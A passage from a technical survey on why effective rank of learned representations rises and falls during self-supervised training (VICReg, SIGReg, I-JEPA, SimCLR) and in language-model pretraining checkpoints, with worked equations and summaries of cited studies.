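The inner sum is the empirical characteristic function of the projected embeddings, a transform that determines their distribution. The term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution, and $w(t)$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If the embeddings projected onto every line follow a standard normal distribution, their joint distribution is an isotropic Gaussian, which has full effective rank. The random Gaussian vectors that satisfied VICReg's anti-collapse terms would also satisfy SIGReg.

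With finite batches, SIGReg enforces full rank only weakly. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined them to a random subspace, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. Every batch that used only 48 dimensions passed the test behind SIGReg, as did 90% of those that used 32.

The reason is sampling noise. If embeddings have equal variance along $r$ of $d$ directions and none along the others, the variance of their projection differs from one random line to another. The variance of that quantity is

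$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

For $d=64$ and $r=48$ this is about 0.0101. But a variance estimated from 256 Gaussian samples also fluctuates, with a variance of about $2/256 \approx 0.0078$, so 48-dimensional batches of that size are hard to tell from Gaussian ones. Checking more lines doesn't help, because neither number depends on the number of lines. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 lowers the sampling noise to about 0.002, and SIGReg then rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

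Das and Chaudhari also tracked the spread of embeddings during training on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They used the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Like effective rank, it equals $r$ when $r$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. With SIGReg and 64-dimensional embeddings, the ratio rose from 22.6 at epoch 40 to 40.0 by epoch 200. With a stricter replacement for SIGReg that separately constrains the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, the ratio was between 49 and 53 from epoch 40 onward.

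The number of directions in use thus depended heavily on the anti-collapse term. This is fairly direct evidence that such terms can set how high and how fast rank rises, although the measure here is the participation ratio of embeddings, and RankMe on representations might behave differently.

### Raising rank by rescaling

A network can raise its rank without changing the information in its vectors. Suppose the vectors vary along two directions, a signal direction with singular value 1 and a nuisance direction with singular value 0.1. Their shares of the sum are 0.909 and 0.091, so RankMe is about 1.36. Multiplying the nuisance coordinate by 10 makes both singular values equal to 1 and raises RankMe to 2.0. The covariance effective rank rises even more, from about 1.06 to 2.0.

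An unregularised linear probe makes exactly the same predictions before and after. If its prediction was $\beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2$, the new best fit is

$$\beta_1 z_1 + \frac{\beta_2}{10}\,(10 z_2)$$

The second coefficient shrinks by the same factor that its coordinate grew. More generally, Thilak and colleagues point out that a single linear layer can change the covariance spectrum arbitrarily. If that layer is invertible, the probe performs the same regardless of the resulting rank. VICReg's variance term encourages this kind of rescaling because it increases the spread of any coordinate whose standard deviation is below 1.

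Most probes are regularised, though, so scale does matter. A ridge penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the fitted contribution of a direction with singular value $\sigma$ by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.01$, this factor is 0.5 for the weak direction and 0.99 after rescaling. Rescaling helps if the weak direction contains information needed for the task. If the direction is irrelevant to the task, rescaling gives the probe more freedom to fit accidental patterns in the training labels.

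Balestriero and LeCun argue similarly for isotropic embeddings. They compare two sets of embeddings with the same total variance and column span (so an unpenalised probe could fit the same functions with either), one with equal eigenvalues and one with unequal. With a ridge penalty, there is always some task on which the probe is more biased with the unequal set. Without a penalty, the probe's coefficients have a larger total variance with the unequal set.

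Neither result shows that raising rank generally helps. The first shows only that an unfavourable task exists, and Das and Chaudhari object that real tasks have structure and may benefit from unequal variances. The second concerns coefficients, which can vary without any effect on predictions. In the example above, the weak direction's coefficient has 100 times the variance of the strong one's, but it multiplies a coordinate that is ten times smaller, so the two contribute equally to the variance of the predictions. Equal variances seem like a sensible precaution when the later tasks are unknown, but that does not establish that higher rank means better features.

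### Nuisance variation that both views share

The agreement term does remove some nuisance variation, but only the part that differs between the views. To see this, split one coordinate of an embedding into three independent parts:

$$z = g + b + e, \qquad z' = g + b + e'$$

Here $g$ is useful for later tasks, $b$ is nuisance variation that both views share, and $e$ and $e'$ are nuisance variation specific to each view, with equal variances. Then

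$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = \operatorname{Var}(g)+\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(e), \qquad \mathbb{E}(z-z')^2 = 2\operatorname{Var}(e)$$

All three parts count equally towards the variance that the anti-collapse term requires, but only $e$ increases the agreement term. A coordinate that contains only shared nuisance, with unit variance and no correlation with the others, adds nothing to VICReg's loss, so the loss is no higher than with a coordinate that identifies the object in the picture.

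The choice of views therefore decides which nuisance variation is free. In SimCLR and VICReg, the position of the crop and the colour tint differ between views, so encoding them has a cost. The grain of the camera sensor or the degree of image compression may survive in both views. In I-JEPA, the student sees part of a photograph and the teacher sees all of it, without colour distortion, so even its overall tint is shared. (Tint could be useful for some tasks, such as identifying flowers, and what counts as nuisance always depends on the task.)

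These results follow from the formulas and show what the losses permit. Only experiments can show how much of a real network's rank consists of nuisance variation that views of an input share. LiDAR would not settle this, because it discounts variation between views of one input but still counts any variation the views share.

### Drive and decay without an explicit term

I-JEPA and similar methods have no variance, covariance or repulsion term, so a constant encoder would minimise their loss, just as it does for the simple agreement loss. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that using a slow moving average of the student's weights as the teacher doesn't rule out collapse. If the student settles at a collapsed solution, the teacher converges to the same solution.

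Such networks nevertheless often train well, so the explanation must involve the path training takes from its starting point. De Melo Costa and colleagues model that path near collapse. They replace the student, teacher and predictor with matrices $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{W}_a$ and $\mathbf{W}_p$, hold the predictor fixed, and study the case where the student and teacher matrices are close to zero. At zero, every input has the same representation. The network collapses if small weights shrink towards zero and escapes if they grow.

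Under an assumption that the relevant matrices share eigenvectors, the problem separates into independent modes. Each mode pairs one direction in the data with one direction in the predictor. Let $w$ be the student's weight along a mode and $w_a$ the teacher's. They change according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sigma w + \gamma w_a, \qquad \frac{dw_a}{dt} = \beta\,(w-w_a)$$

The decay $\sigma$ pulls the student's weight towards zero, because a smaller weight gives a smaller prediction. The drive $\gamma$ pulls the weight towards what the teacher encodes. The rate $\beta$ sets how quickly the teacher follows the student.

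Solutions of such equations are sums of exponentials $e^{\lambda t}$. Writing $\mu=\gamma/\sigma$ for the ratio of drive to decay, the growth rates $\lambda$ satisfy

$$\lambda^2 + (\beta+\sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0$$

The product of the two roots is $\beta\sigma(1-\mu)$. If $\mu$ is greater than 1, this product is negative, so one root is positive and the mode grows. If $\mu$ is less than 1, both roots have negative real parts and the mode dies out.

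For $\beta=\sigma=1$ and $\mu=2$, the equation is $\lambda^2+2\lambda-1=0$, with roots of about +0.41 and −2.41, so the weight grows by roughly 50% per unit of time. With $\mu=0.5$, the roots are −0.29 and −1.71, so the weight decays. Slowing the teacher to $\beta=0.1$ with $\mu=2$ cuts the growth rate from 0.41 to 0.08, but the weight still grows. In this model, the moving average affects how fast the weight grows or decays, but doesn't by itself determine whether the network collapses.

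The ratio $\mu$ is also the product of a data factor and a predictor factor. The data factor depends on how strongly the visible part of the input is related to the whole along that direction, and heavy masking can lower it. The predictor factor falls as the predictor's weights grow. Doubling these weights doubles the drive but quadruples the decay, which halves $\mu$.

### Counting the modes that escape

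The number of directions that can grow limits the rank that emerges from near-collapse. Suppose the data has three directions with factors 2, 1.5 and 0.4, and the predictor has two with factors 1 and 0.6. Of the six products of a data factor and a predictor factor, only 2, 1.5 and 1.2 exceed 1, so three modes grow. These modes involve only two data directions and two predictor directions, so the growing part of the encoder has a rank of at most 2. De Melo Costa and colleagues call this limit the rank budget.

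The budget is an upper limit, and the effective rank can be far below it. In the linear model with a fixed predictor, the modes never stop growing, so the fastest one eventually becomes much larger than the others. Take two modes that start at the same size, with $\beta=\sigma=1$ and $\mu$ equal to 2 and 1.5. After 20 units of time, the first is about 44 times as large as the second, and RankMe is only about 1.1. De Melo Costa and colleagues simulated 17 settings of this kind, and the effective rank fell to between 1.00 and 1.04 in all of them. High rank therefore also requires something missing from the fixed-predictor model, such as a predictor that adapts as the encoder grows.

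They tested the budget on three tabular datasets (helena, aloi and jannis), using linear encoders and trainable predictors. For each dataset, they combined nine predictor scales, from 0.0001 to 10, with ten levels of masking and three random seeds. Of the 810 runs, 804 finished. They compared the budget at the end of training with the RankMe of the representations using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, measures how well two orderings agree.

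| Dataset | Rank budget | Largest $\mu$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| helena | 0.906 | 0.844 |
| aloi | 0.905 | 0.493 |
| jannis | 0.619 | 0.470 |

The number of modes predicts rank better than the strongest mode alone. De Melo Costa and colleagues attribute the weaker result on jannis to its nearly equal leading eigenvalues, which make individual modes hard to tell apart.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, the predictor scales span five orders of magnitude, so the runs range from healthy to badly collapsed, and separating those extremes is enough to produce a high correlation. Second, the correlations in the table ignore the sign of drive. Keeping the sign, as the exact theory does, gives almost the same correlation on helena but only 0.672 on aloi.

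The theory does much worse on the transformer that De Melo Costa and colleagues trained on jannis in 23 settings. In five settings, the median $\mu$ at the start of training was above 1, so at least half of the measured modes should have grown, but four of the five failed to learn. Six of the seven successful settings had a median below 1. For example, one level of masking had a median of 2.67 but ended with a rank of 4.7 and chance-like accuracy, while a larger predictor scale had a median of 0.71 and ended with the highest rank of all 23 settings. The failures with a median well above 1 suggest that the linear criterion leaves out something important about the transformer. A median below 1 is compatible with escape, since a few modes may still exceed the threshold.

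The link between the initial budget and rank also transfers poorly to images. I-JEPA runs on CIFAR-10 started with a median $\mu$ of about 0.008, but their rank still rose about ninefold. De Melo Costa and colleagues claim a quantitative link only for tabular data. For images, they found a difference between the standard predictor and ResidualPred only after the predictor had trained for a few steps.

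### SIGReg and VICReg in the same model

The drive-decay model also gives a different view of the explicit terms. Close to collapse, SIGReg acts like negative weight decay on the embeddings. If $p$ is the predictor's contribution to the decay of a mode, SIGReg reduces it to $p-\rho$, where $\rho$ grows with the weight on SIGReg. As long as $p$ is larger than $\rho$, the mode escapes when

$$\mu > 1-\frac{\rho}{p}$$

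VICReg's variance term has the same form, with its own constant in place of $\rho$. Its covariance term has a negligible effect while the weights are small, because its gradient is cubic in them. Ordinary weight decay on the encoder instead raises the threshold above 1.

When $p=1$, a SIGReg dose of $\rho=0.6$ lowers the threshold to 0.4, so the mode with $\mu=0.5$, which decayed in the earlier example, now grows at a rate of about 0.07. A larger dose lets even weaker modes grow, which raises the cap on early rank.

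De Melo Costa and colleagues checked these formulas, and those for five other anti-collapse mechanisms, in 152 simulations, and the predicted number of escaping modes was correct in every one. The simulations used the same linear model that the formulas were derived from, so this result confirms the algebra but is only weak evidence about deep networks.

In this model, an explicit term against collapse changes which modes can grow, but the data factor still favours directions in which the visible part is strongly related to the whole. Those directions could include nuisance features that the part and the whole share. For example, an image's overall tint is easy to predict from almost any visible patch, so a direction that encodes tint might escape collapse as readily as one that encodes an object's category.

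### Learning directions one after another

Modes with different growth rates also reach a noticeable size at different times. If the two earlier modes, with $\mu=2$ and $\mu=1.5$, both start at 0.001, the first reaches a size of 1 after about 17 units of time and the second after about 31. If each stops growing at that size, the effective rank stays close to 1 for a while and then climbs to 2. With many modes, rank rises in a series of steps.

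In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that when a linearised version of Barlow Twins starts from small weights, its embedding gains one direction at a time, starting with those with the largest eigenvalues in a matrix built from the views. They saw similar steps in deep ResNets trained with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg.

Stepwise learning explains a rise in rank whether or not the new directions are useful, because the order in which the network learns them depends on the views and the data, not on labels. The steps are clearest when training starts from very small weights. With larger initial weights, many directions may already have noticeable variance, so the early part of a rank curve could look quite different.

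### What this means for I-JEPA's early rise

Thilak and colleagues postulate that rank is inflated early in I-JEPA training because joint-embedding methods include explicit or implicit measures against collapse. On this view, these measures make embeddings vary along some directions that are useless for the training task, so the early rank reflects arbitrary attributes that regularisation has spread out.

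This remains a conjecture for I-JEPA, which has no explicit anti-collapse term. Giakoumoglou and colleagues classify it as relying on its momentum encoder, the slowly averaged teacher, to prevent collapse. The rank curve shows that the student's representations used more directions early on, but not what those directions encoded or what produced them. LiDAR started low and climbed steadily, which is consistent with the conjecture because it suggests that much of the early variation was between views of the same image. That pattern would be equally consistent with a half-trained encoder that has not yet learned to ignore which parts of the image are hidden.

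The drive-decay model describes an implicit way for rank to rise, but it doesn't directly support the conjecture. In the model, directions grow when the visible part is informative about the whole, whereas Thilak and colleagues mean directions that don't help with prediction. The model also applies only near collapse, so it doesn't explain why rank would fall again after rising.

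## Why rank can fall later in training

After its early rise, rank can fall because the model is discarding nuisance variation or because it is losing directions that later tasks would use. Effective rank alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, and the size of the fall can be misleading.

Suppose a representation has six directions, each with a singular value of 1, and later tasks need only two of them. Training then shrinks some of the singular values to 0.1.

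| Directions that shrink to 0.1 | RankMe | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All four nuisance directions | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| One useful direction | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Both useful directions | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Shedding the nuisance is harmless but lowers rank the most, even more than weakening both useful directions. An unregularised linear probe would do equally well in all four rows, but a regularised one would make less use of a shrunken direction. If a useful direction vanished completely, no probe could recover it, yet RankMe would fall only to 5.

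A model can also lose signal while its rank rises. In the second row, the nuisance is weak and RankMe is 3.5. If the nuisance directions grow back to 1 while one useful direction shrinks to 0.1, RankMe rises to 5.3. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) describes 13 LeJEPA runs in which the features got worse while RankMe rose.

### Shedding what the views do not share

The agreement term can produce a harmless fall, because it penalises nuisance variation that differs between two views. If a weight $w$ scales a view-specific nuisance of unit variance, the agreement cost is $2w^2$, and gradient descent gives

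$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -4w$$

The weight therefore shrinks exponentially. If all four nuisance directions in the example are view-specific, rank falls from 6 and levels off at 2, and probe accuracy holds steady or improves. (This ignores any anti-collapse term, which would push back.)

In I-JEPA, whatever can't be inferred about an image from its visible part corresponds to view-specific nuisance. In the drive-decay model, a direction shrinks if its ratio of drive to decay, $\mu$, is below 1, and $\mu$ falls as the predictor's weights grow. Suppose three directions have ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.2. If the predictor's weights grow by 40%, the ratios fall to about 1.43, 1.07 and 0.86, so the weakest direction, which had been growing, starts to shrink. This might make rank fall late in training, but that is an extrapolation, because De Melo Costa and colleagues derived the threshold for an encoder close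 to collapse and a fixed predictor.

Unpredictable variation can be useful, though. The exact position of each blade of grass probably doesn't matter for recognising a horse, but the missing word in a sentence often matters a great deal. In Dinh and Vo's text model, effective rank on held-out sentences settled near 4.66 by about step 2,000. It spiked at step 9,340, then collapsed to 1.57, and the features transferred poorly. Rank on the training sentences rose to between 494 and 545, so tracking only those sentences would have missed the collapse.

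LiDAR helps distinguish some of these cases. Thilak and colleagues prove that adding coordinates of independent noise to an embedding barely raises LiDAR if a stabilising constant in its formula is small enough. In the six-direction example, assume the two useful directions are the same in every view. If the nuisance is view-specific, LiDAR is 2 both before and after the nuisance shrinks, but drops to about 1.06 if one useful direction shrinks. If the views share the nuisance, LiDAR falls from 6 to about 2.2 when the nuisance shrinks.

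In I-JEPA, LiDAR rose while RankMe fell, which favours the explanation that rank falls because the model discards view-specific nuisance information. This evidence is weaker because Thilak and colleagues computed RankMe from the student's representations of whole images but LiDAR from the masked-image vectors that enter the loss. LiDAR also depends on the ratio of variation between images to variation between views, so it can miss shrinkage in a useful direction if both kinds of variation shrink together.

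### Augmentation that is too strong

Jing and colleagues offer a theory of how contrastive training loses directions. They start with a single linear layer, $z = Wx$, and SimCLR's type of loss. The weights then follow

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{aug}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images, and $\Sigma_{\text{aug}}$ is the corresponding covariance for views of one image. If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. $W$ grows along directions where images differ more than views do, and shrinks along directions where views differ more.

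For example, if the images vary equally in two directions, with a data term of 1 for both, and augmentation adds no variance in the first and a variance of 1.5 in the second, the eigenvalues of $X$ are 1 and −0.5. If both weights start at 1, they reach about 7.4 and 0.37 after two units of time, and RankMe falls from 2 to about 1.2.

This fall starts immediately, so a fixed $X$ doesn't explain why rank would rise first. But $X$ changes during a real run because it gives more weight to pairs of images that the network still confuses. Late in training, these may be pairs of very similar images, which might differ less along some directions than two strongly distorted views of one photograph do. Those directions would then switch from growing to shrinking, which would make rank fall late in training, though the fixed-$X$ result doesn't cover this case.

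This mechanism can produce either kind of fall, because a direction that augmentation removes, such as one that encodes colour, may be irrelevant to one task and useful for another.

*Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) also links collapse in the projector to the strength and number of augmentations. According to its analysis, the projector can keep more of its rank if the encoder maps the directions that augmentation alters into a small subspace. The embedding's rank can therefore fall without an equal fall in the representation's rank.

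### Small directions that lag behind

Jing and colleagues found a second mechanism that works even when augmentation is weak and every eigenvalue of $X$ is positive or zero. It requires at least two linear layers, $z = W_2W_1x$. During training the layers align, so that each direction passes through one singular value in each layer. Write these as $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and let $\chi$ be the strength of $X$ along that direction. Then

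$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \chi\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \chi\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

Growth is slow when the singular values are small, so directions that start small fall further behind. If the two layers have equal singular values, the product $s=\sigma_1\sigma_2$ follows $ds/dt = 2\chi s^2$. Two directions with $\chi=1$ that start at $s=0.1$ and $s=0.05$ reach 0.5 and about 0.083 after four units of time, so their ratio grows from 2 to 6. Rank falls from about 1.9 to 1.5, even though both directions grow and the loss favours them equally.

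In simulations of small networks, Jing and colleagues found that adding layers made more dimensions collapse, with or without ReLU. But this bias toward low rank seems a poor explanation for a late fall on its own. It acts from the start of training, when differences in the directions' initial sizes matter most, and rank would recover if the leading directions stopped growing and the others caught up. The bias fits a low plateau or a slow, stepwise climb better than a rise followed by a drop.

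The two mechanisms also change the raw singular values differently. Strong augmentation shrinks some of them towards zero, while the low-rank bias makes all of them grow at different rates. Effective rank does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values.

### A few samples that fit no class

A third account does predict early gains followed by slow decline. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained networks to map each image to a vector for its class. The loss was the squared distance between the network's output and that vector. Unlike in ordinary classification, the class vectors were also trainable, so the loss would be zero if all images and classes shared one vector. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the class vectors moved closer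 together.

To explain this, Yao and colleagues removed the network and let the vectors move freely. Most samples $u_{i\alpha}$ are attracted only to their own class vector $v_i$. A small fraction $r$ of frustrated samples $s_\alpha$, which the network can't classify consistently, are attracted to every class vector:

$$\ell = \sum_{i,\alpha}\lVert u_{i\alpha}-v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i,\alpha}\lVert s_\alpha-v_i\rVert^2$$

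An ordinary sample comes to rest on its class vector, and a frustrated sample at the average of all class vectors, $\bar v$. Each class vector comes to rest at the mean of the samples attached to it, which gives

$$v_i = (1-r)\,v_i + r\,\bar v$$

For any $r$ above zero, this holds only if every class vector equals $\bar v$, so the classes eventually merge. With many samples per class, ordinary samples approach their class vector at a rate $\gamma$, while the classes approach each other at a rate of about $\gamma r$. If 5% of samples are frustrated, the classes merge about 20 times more slowly than ordinary samples approach their class vectors. Without frustrated samples, the classes generally stay apart.

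In self-supervised training, individual images take the place of classes, and their views the place of samples. A frustrated view might be a crop of plain blue sky that could have come from hundreds of photographs. Yao and colleagues also list limited model capacity as a source of frustration. This fits a finding in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak) that SimSiam, which has no repulsion term, is very sensitive to model size and can suffer partial dimensional collapse.

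The frustrated-sample model doesn't directly predict a late fall in rank. Yao and colleagues tracked distances between class vectors, and their equations imply a different curve for rank. With two classes in five dimensions and random starting vectors, the covariance effective rank drops from about 5 to 1 while the fit is improving, because the samples converge on their class vectors and so all end up on the line between the two classes. The classes then move towards each other along that line, and the covariance effective rank stays at 1. The uncentred RankMe could keep falling during this phase, because the mean becomes large relative to the difference between the classes.

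The equations don't fully explain the decline in accuracy either. In them, all differences between classes shrink at the same rate, so the classes keep their relative positions. Assigning each ordinary sample to its nearest class vector would still give the right class. For accuracy to fall, something outside the equations, such as noise from training on small batches, has to become large relative to the shrinking differences.

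Stop-gradient, which blocks gradients through the target side of the loss, can keep classes from merging completely. Yao and colleagues added a shared linear layer $W$ that predicts class vectors from samples and samples from class vectors. Without stop-gradient, complete merging is still the only equilibrium. With stop-gradient, the classes merge along directions where $W^2$ has an eigenvalue of 1, but they can stay apart along directions where the eigenvalue is $1-r$. In a 200-epoch run on MNIST with stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high and the smallest distance between class vectors levelled off.

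This version could produce a partial fall in rank, since some directions vanish while others remain. I-JEPA also blocks gradients through its targets, but its teacher changes slowly and its predictor receives masked images, so the result may not apply to it.

Shrinking distances alone don't prove that frustrated samples are responsible. Yao and colleagues also tested a linear network with a controlled fraction of mismatched samples. The late decline was faster with more mismatches, as predicted, but distances shrank even without any. When a network can't fit its targets perfectly, it can reduce the squared error by scaling down all its outputs, which leaves effective rank unchanged.

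A similar slow reversal occurs outside self-supervised learning. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) analyses two-layer networks in which the first layer's alignment with a feature rises quickly and then, in some regimes, decays to zero on a slower time scale. A network can therefore lose a useful direction late in training even when the loss function and the data stay the same.

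### Where in the network the variance disappears

A falling rank at one layer also doesn't show which part of the network caused it. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, treat the last two layers before the loss as linear, with weights $W_{l-1}$ and $W_l$. If the features entering them have covariance $\Sigma$, the variance along a unit output direction $u$ is

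$$\lambda = \big\lVert u^\top W_l\,W_{l-1}\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big\rVert^2$$

This can be close to zero for four reasons:

- **Weight shrinkage:** the last layer's weights along $u$ are tiny.
- **Misalignment between layers:** the last layer reads from directions that the layer before it has almost switched off.
- **Misalignment with the features:** the two layers together read from directions in which the incoming features barely vary, although other directions vary more.
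- **Degenerate features:** the incoming features vary in too few directions for any choice of weights to give a full-rank output.

Either kind of misalignment can occur even when the earlier weights have full rank. For example, if $W_{l-1}$ multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 0.01, it has full rank, but an output that depends only on the second coordinate will have almost no variance.

Manna and colleagues go further and claim that misalignment can cause collapse even if the earlier weights and features are well conditioned, meaning that no direction is much weaker than the others. That can't be right for a layer that doesn't widen its input, because if neither $W_{l-1}$ nor $\Sigma$ has a weak direction, the output variance can be tiny only if the last layer's own weights are tiny. A layer that widens its input always leaves some output directions unused, so this argument doesn't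 apply to it.

In one set of SimCLR experiments, rank fell mostly in the layer that feeds the loss. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer lost many directions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, while the spectrum of the layer before it hardly changed. Useful information may therefore survive one layer earlier even after rank has fallen at the output.

These four causes describe rank at a single checkpoint, so they don't predict how it changes over training. Explaining a late fall would require computing the factors in the formula at the peak and again afterwards to see which changed.

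### The cause of the fall in I-JEPA

No study has established why rank falls in I-JEPA. Thilak and colleagues suggest that the extra early directions come from measures against collapse, but they didn't test what the model discarded afterwards. Jing and colleagues' theory relies on contrastive repulsion, which I-JEPA lacks, and Yao and colleagues don't model a masked predictor like I-JEPA's.

At least part of the fall in rank seems most likely to happen because the network discards nuisance information, since probe accuracy in one run probably rose by more than 10 points after rank peaked. The network could still have lost some useful directions while improving others by more. Accuracy could also decline when training ran too long, so the network may discard harmless information early in the fall but lose useful signal later.

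The explanations do make different predictions that experiments could check.

| Explanation | What should happen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shedding nuisance | The directions that later shrink contribute little to probes | Delete those directions at the rank peak and refit the probe |
| Strong augmentation | Directions that vary more between views than between images shrink | Weaken the augmentation |
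| Low-rank bias | All directions grow, but small ones lag | Use fewer layers |
| Frustrated samples | Images or classes move together slowly | Halve the share of ambiguous samples, which should double the time this takes |
| Variance lost in the last layer | The spectrum one layer earlier changes little | Measure both layers before and after the peak |

The deletion test seems the most informative for I-JEPA, because it directly measures whether the shrinking directions were useful. It should cover several tasks, since a direction irrelevant to classifying objects may still help with counting or judging distance.

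Another approach is to measure what the variance encodes. Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, trained a model on 57,903 scientific articles to predict one aspect of an article, such as its method, from the others. In the input features, 86% of the variance distinguished one article from another and 0.4% distinguished the types of aspect. In the trained vectors, only 0.4% distinguished articles and 99.6% distinguished types of aspect. Effective rank looked healthy, at between 18 and 47 out of a possible 128, but the model's predictions identified the right article no better than chance.

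Rabby and Auer also prove that the loss has global minima both with and without information about individual articles, so reaching a minimum doesn't guarantee that this information survives. For I-JEPA, a similar measurement could split the variance at each checkpoint into parts due to object category, lighting, position and masking. If the shares for masking and lighting fell after rank peaked while the share for category grew, that would be good evidence that training was removing nuisance variation.

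## Language models: rank falls, rises and falls again

The evidence that I-JEPA's rank falls late in training comes from one paper's runs. Anyone can measure rank in language models over the whole of pretraining, because some developers publish checkpoints from throughout the process. In these checkpoints, effective rank usually drops at the very start, climbs, and then drops again. The models keep improving at several tasks during the second drop.

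### Three phases in published checkpoints

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured two families of models. Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order. The institute AI2 trained OLMo-2 on about 4 trillion tokens, and Li and colleagues used its 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions (1B and 7B).

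They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and kept one vector per passage, the last layer's output at the last token. The model computes its next-token prediction directly from this vector. In that respect, the vector is more like the embedding in a joint-embedding method, which is used to compute the loss, than the representation that users keep.

Li and colleagues call their measure RankMe, but they compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It is therefore the covariance effective rank, and its curves aren't directly comparable with the RankMe curves in the image papers. Their 15,000 passages should be enough to estimate it, since that is several times the dimension of the vectors in a model such as Pythia-1.4B (2,048).

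The curves had three phases:

- **Initial drop:** rank fell quickly while the learning rate was still ramping up from near zero. Li and colleagues call this "warmup".
- **Expansion:** rank then grew two- to threefold. They call this phase "entropy-seeking".
- **Contraction:** rank fell again as the variance concentrated in the leading directions. Their name for this is "compression-seeking".

The training loss fell almost steadily during these changes in rank, so the loss curve did not show them. α-ReQ moved in the opposite direction to rank, as expected. In OLMo-2 7B, further expansions and contractions followed late in training, so the three phases describe the main pattern but do not fully describe every run.

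The pattern held when Li and colleagues changed the number of passages, their length and the dataset they came from. It also appeared in intermediate layers and in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters. These checks make a measurement artefact less likely, but they all come from a small number of training runs. The Pythia models were also trained on the same text in the same order, so any effect peculiar to that order could appear in all of them.

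The initial drop probably reflects the random starting weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared two 28-layer models as they trained on time series, one starting from random weights and the other from a pretrained language model. In the randomly initialized model, vectors were spread almost evenly over all directions at first, and their covariance effective rank then collapsed in nearly every layer. In the pretrained model, average rank on time series fell only moderately, and rank rose in the middle layers.

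On text, however, the pretrained model's rank dropped sharply as it trained on time series, which the paper interprets as the model forgetting directions specific to language. A steep drop can therefore mean that a network is starting to organise random vectors or that it is losing something it had learned. In the frozen-predictor runs of I-JEPA, a steep early drop meant that training had failed, whereas the language models' rank recovers after the drop.

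### Other measurements of checkpoints

Later measurements show the same three phases. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, ran 96 long books, scientific papers and government reports through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, from its random initial weights to the final step, 143,000. They used the participation ratio to count how many directions the token vectors use within a single document, rather than comparing one vector per passage. In the later half of the layers, the count dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. At the final checkpoint it was about 27 out of a possible 2,048.

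Song and colleagues also left out the last layer, the first 16 tokens of each document, and any token whose vector was more than eight times as long as the median. A few very long vectors can dominate a covariance matrix and push its effective rank towards 1, but the pattern survives without them. Li and colleagues had already analysed Pythia-1.4B, so the newer result doesn't show whether a new run with the same recipe would follow the same curve. It does confirm the pattern for a different measure, different texts and different layers.

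In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) estimated how much information the vectors in OLMo-2 checkpoints carry about the input token and about the next token. In the 7B and 32B models, information about the next token rose first. Information about the input started to fall around the time the loss began to level off. SmolLM2 and Pythia, two other model families with published checkpoints, followed a similar pattern.

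This is not necessarily the same expansion and contraction, because information about the input can fall while rank rises. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only two tokens, equally common, and always gives each its own vector. The vectors use two directions and identify the token perfectly, which is one bit of information. Now suppose the vectors also depend on context, and each token's vectors spread evenly over the same four directions. The model uses twice as many directions, but a vector no longer gives any information about which token produced it. Real models are nowhere near this extreme, but the example shows why the two curves need not turn at the same time.

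The two sets of findings do seem to differ for OLMo-2 1B. Li and colleagues report all three phases of rank at this size, but Conklin and colleagues found that the model expanded normally, then failed to compress and oscillated while drifting slowly away from their theoretical optimum.

*The Shape of Learning* (2023) found part of this pattern in another quantity, intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a vector among its neighbours. A curve that winds through a hundred directions, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) found a different pattern in the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. Their intrinsic dimension quickly reached a low value and then stayed roughly stable.

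| Study | Models | Vectors and measure | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo-2 | Last token, covariance effective rank | Drop, rise, drop; more cycles in OLMo-2 7B |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Tokens within a document, participation ratio | Drop, rise, late drop |
| Conklin and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B and 32B | All layers, information about input and output | Expansion, then compression |
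| Conklin and colleagues | OLMo-2 1B | The same | Expansion without compression |
| *The Shape of Learning* | Several language models | Internal vectors, intrinsic dimension | Sharp rise, then decline |
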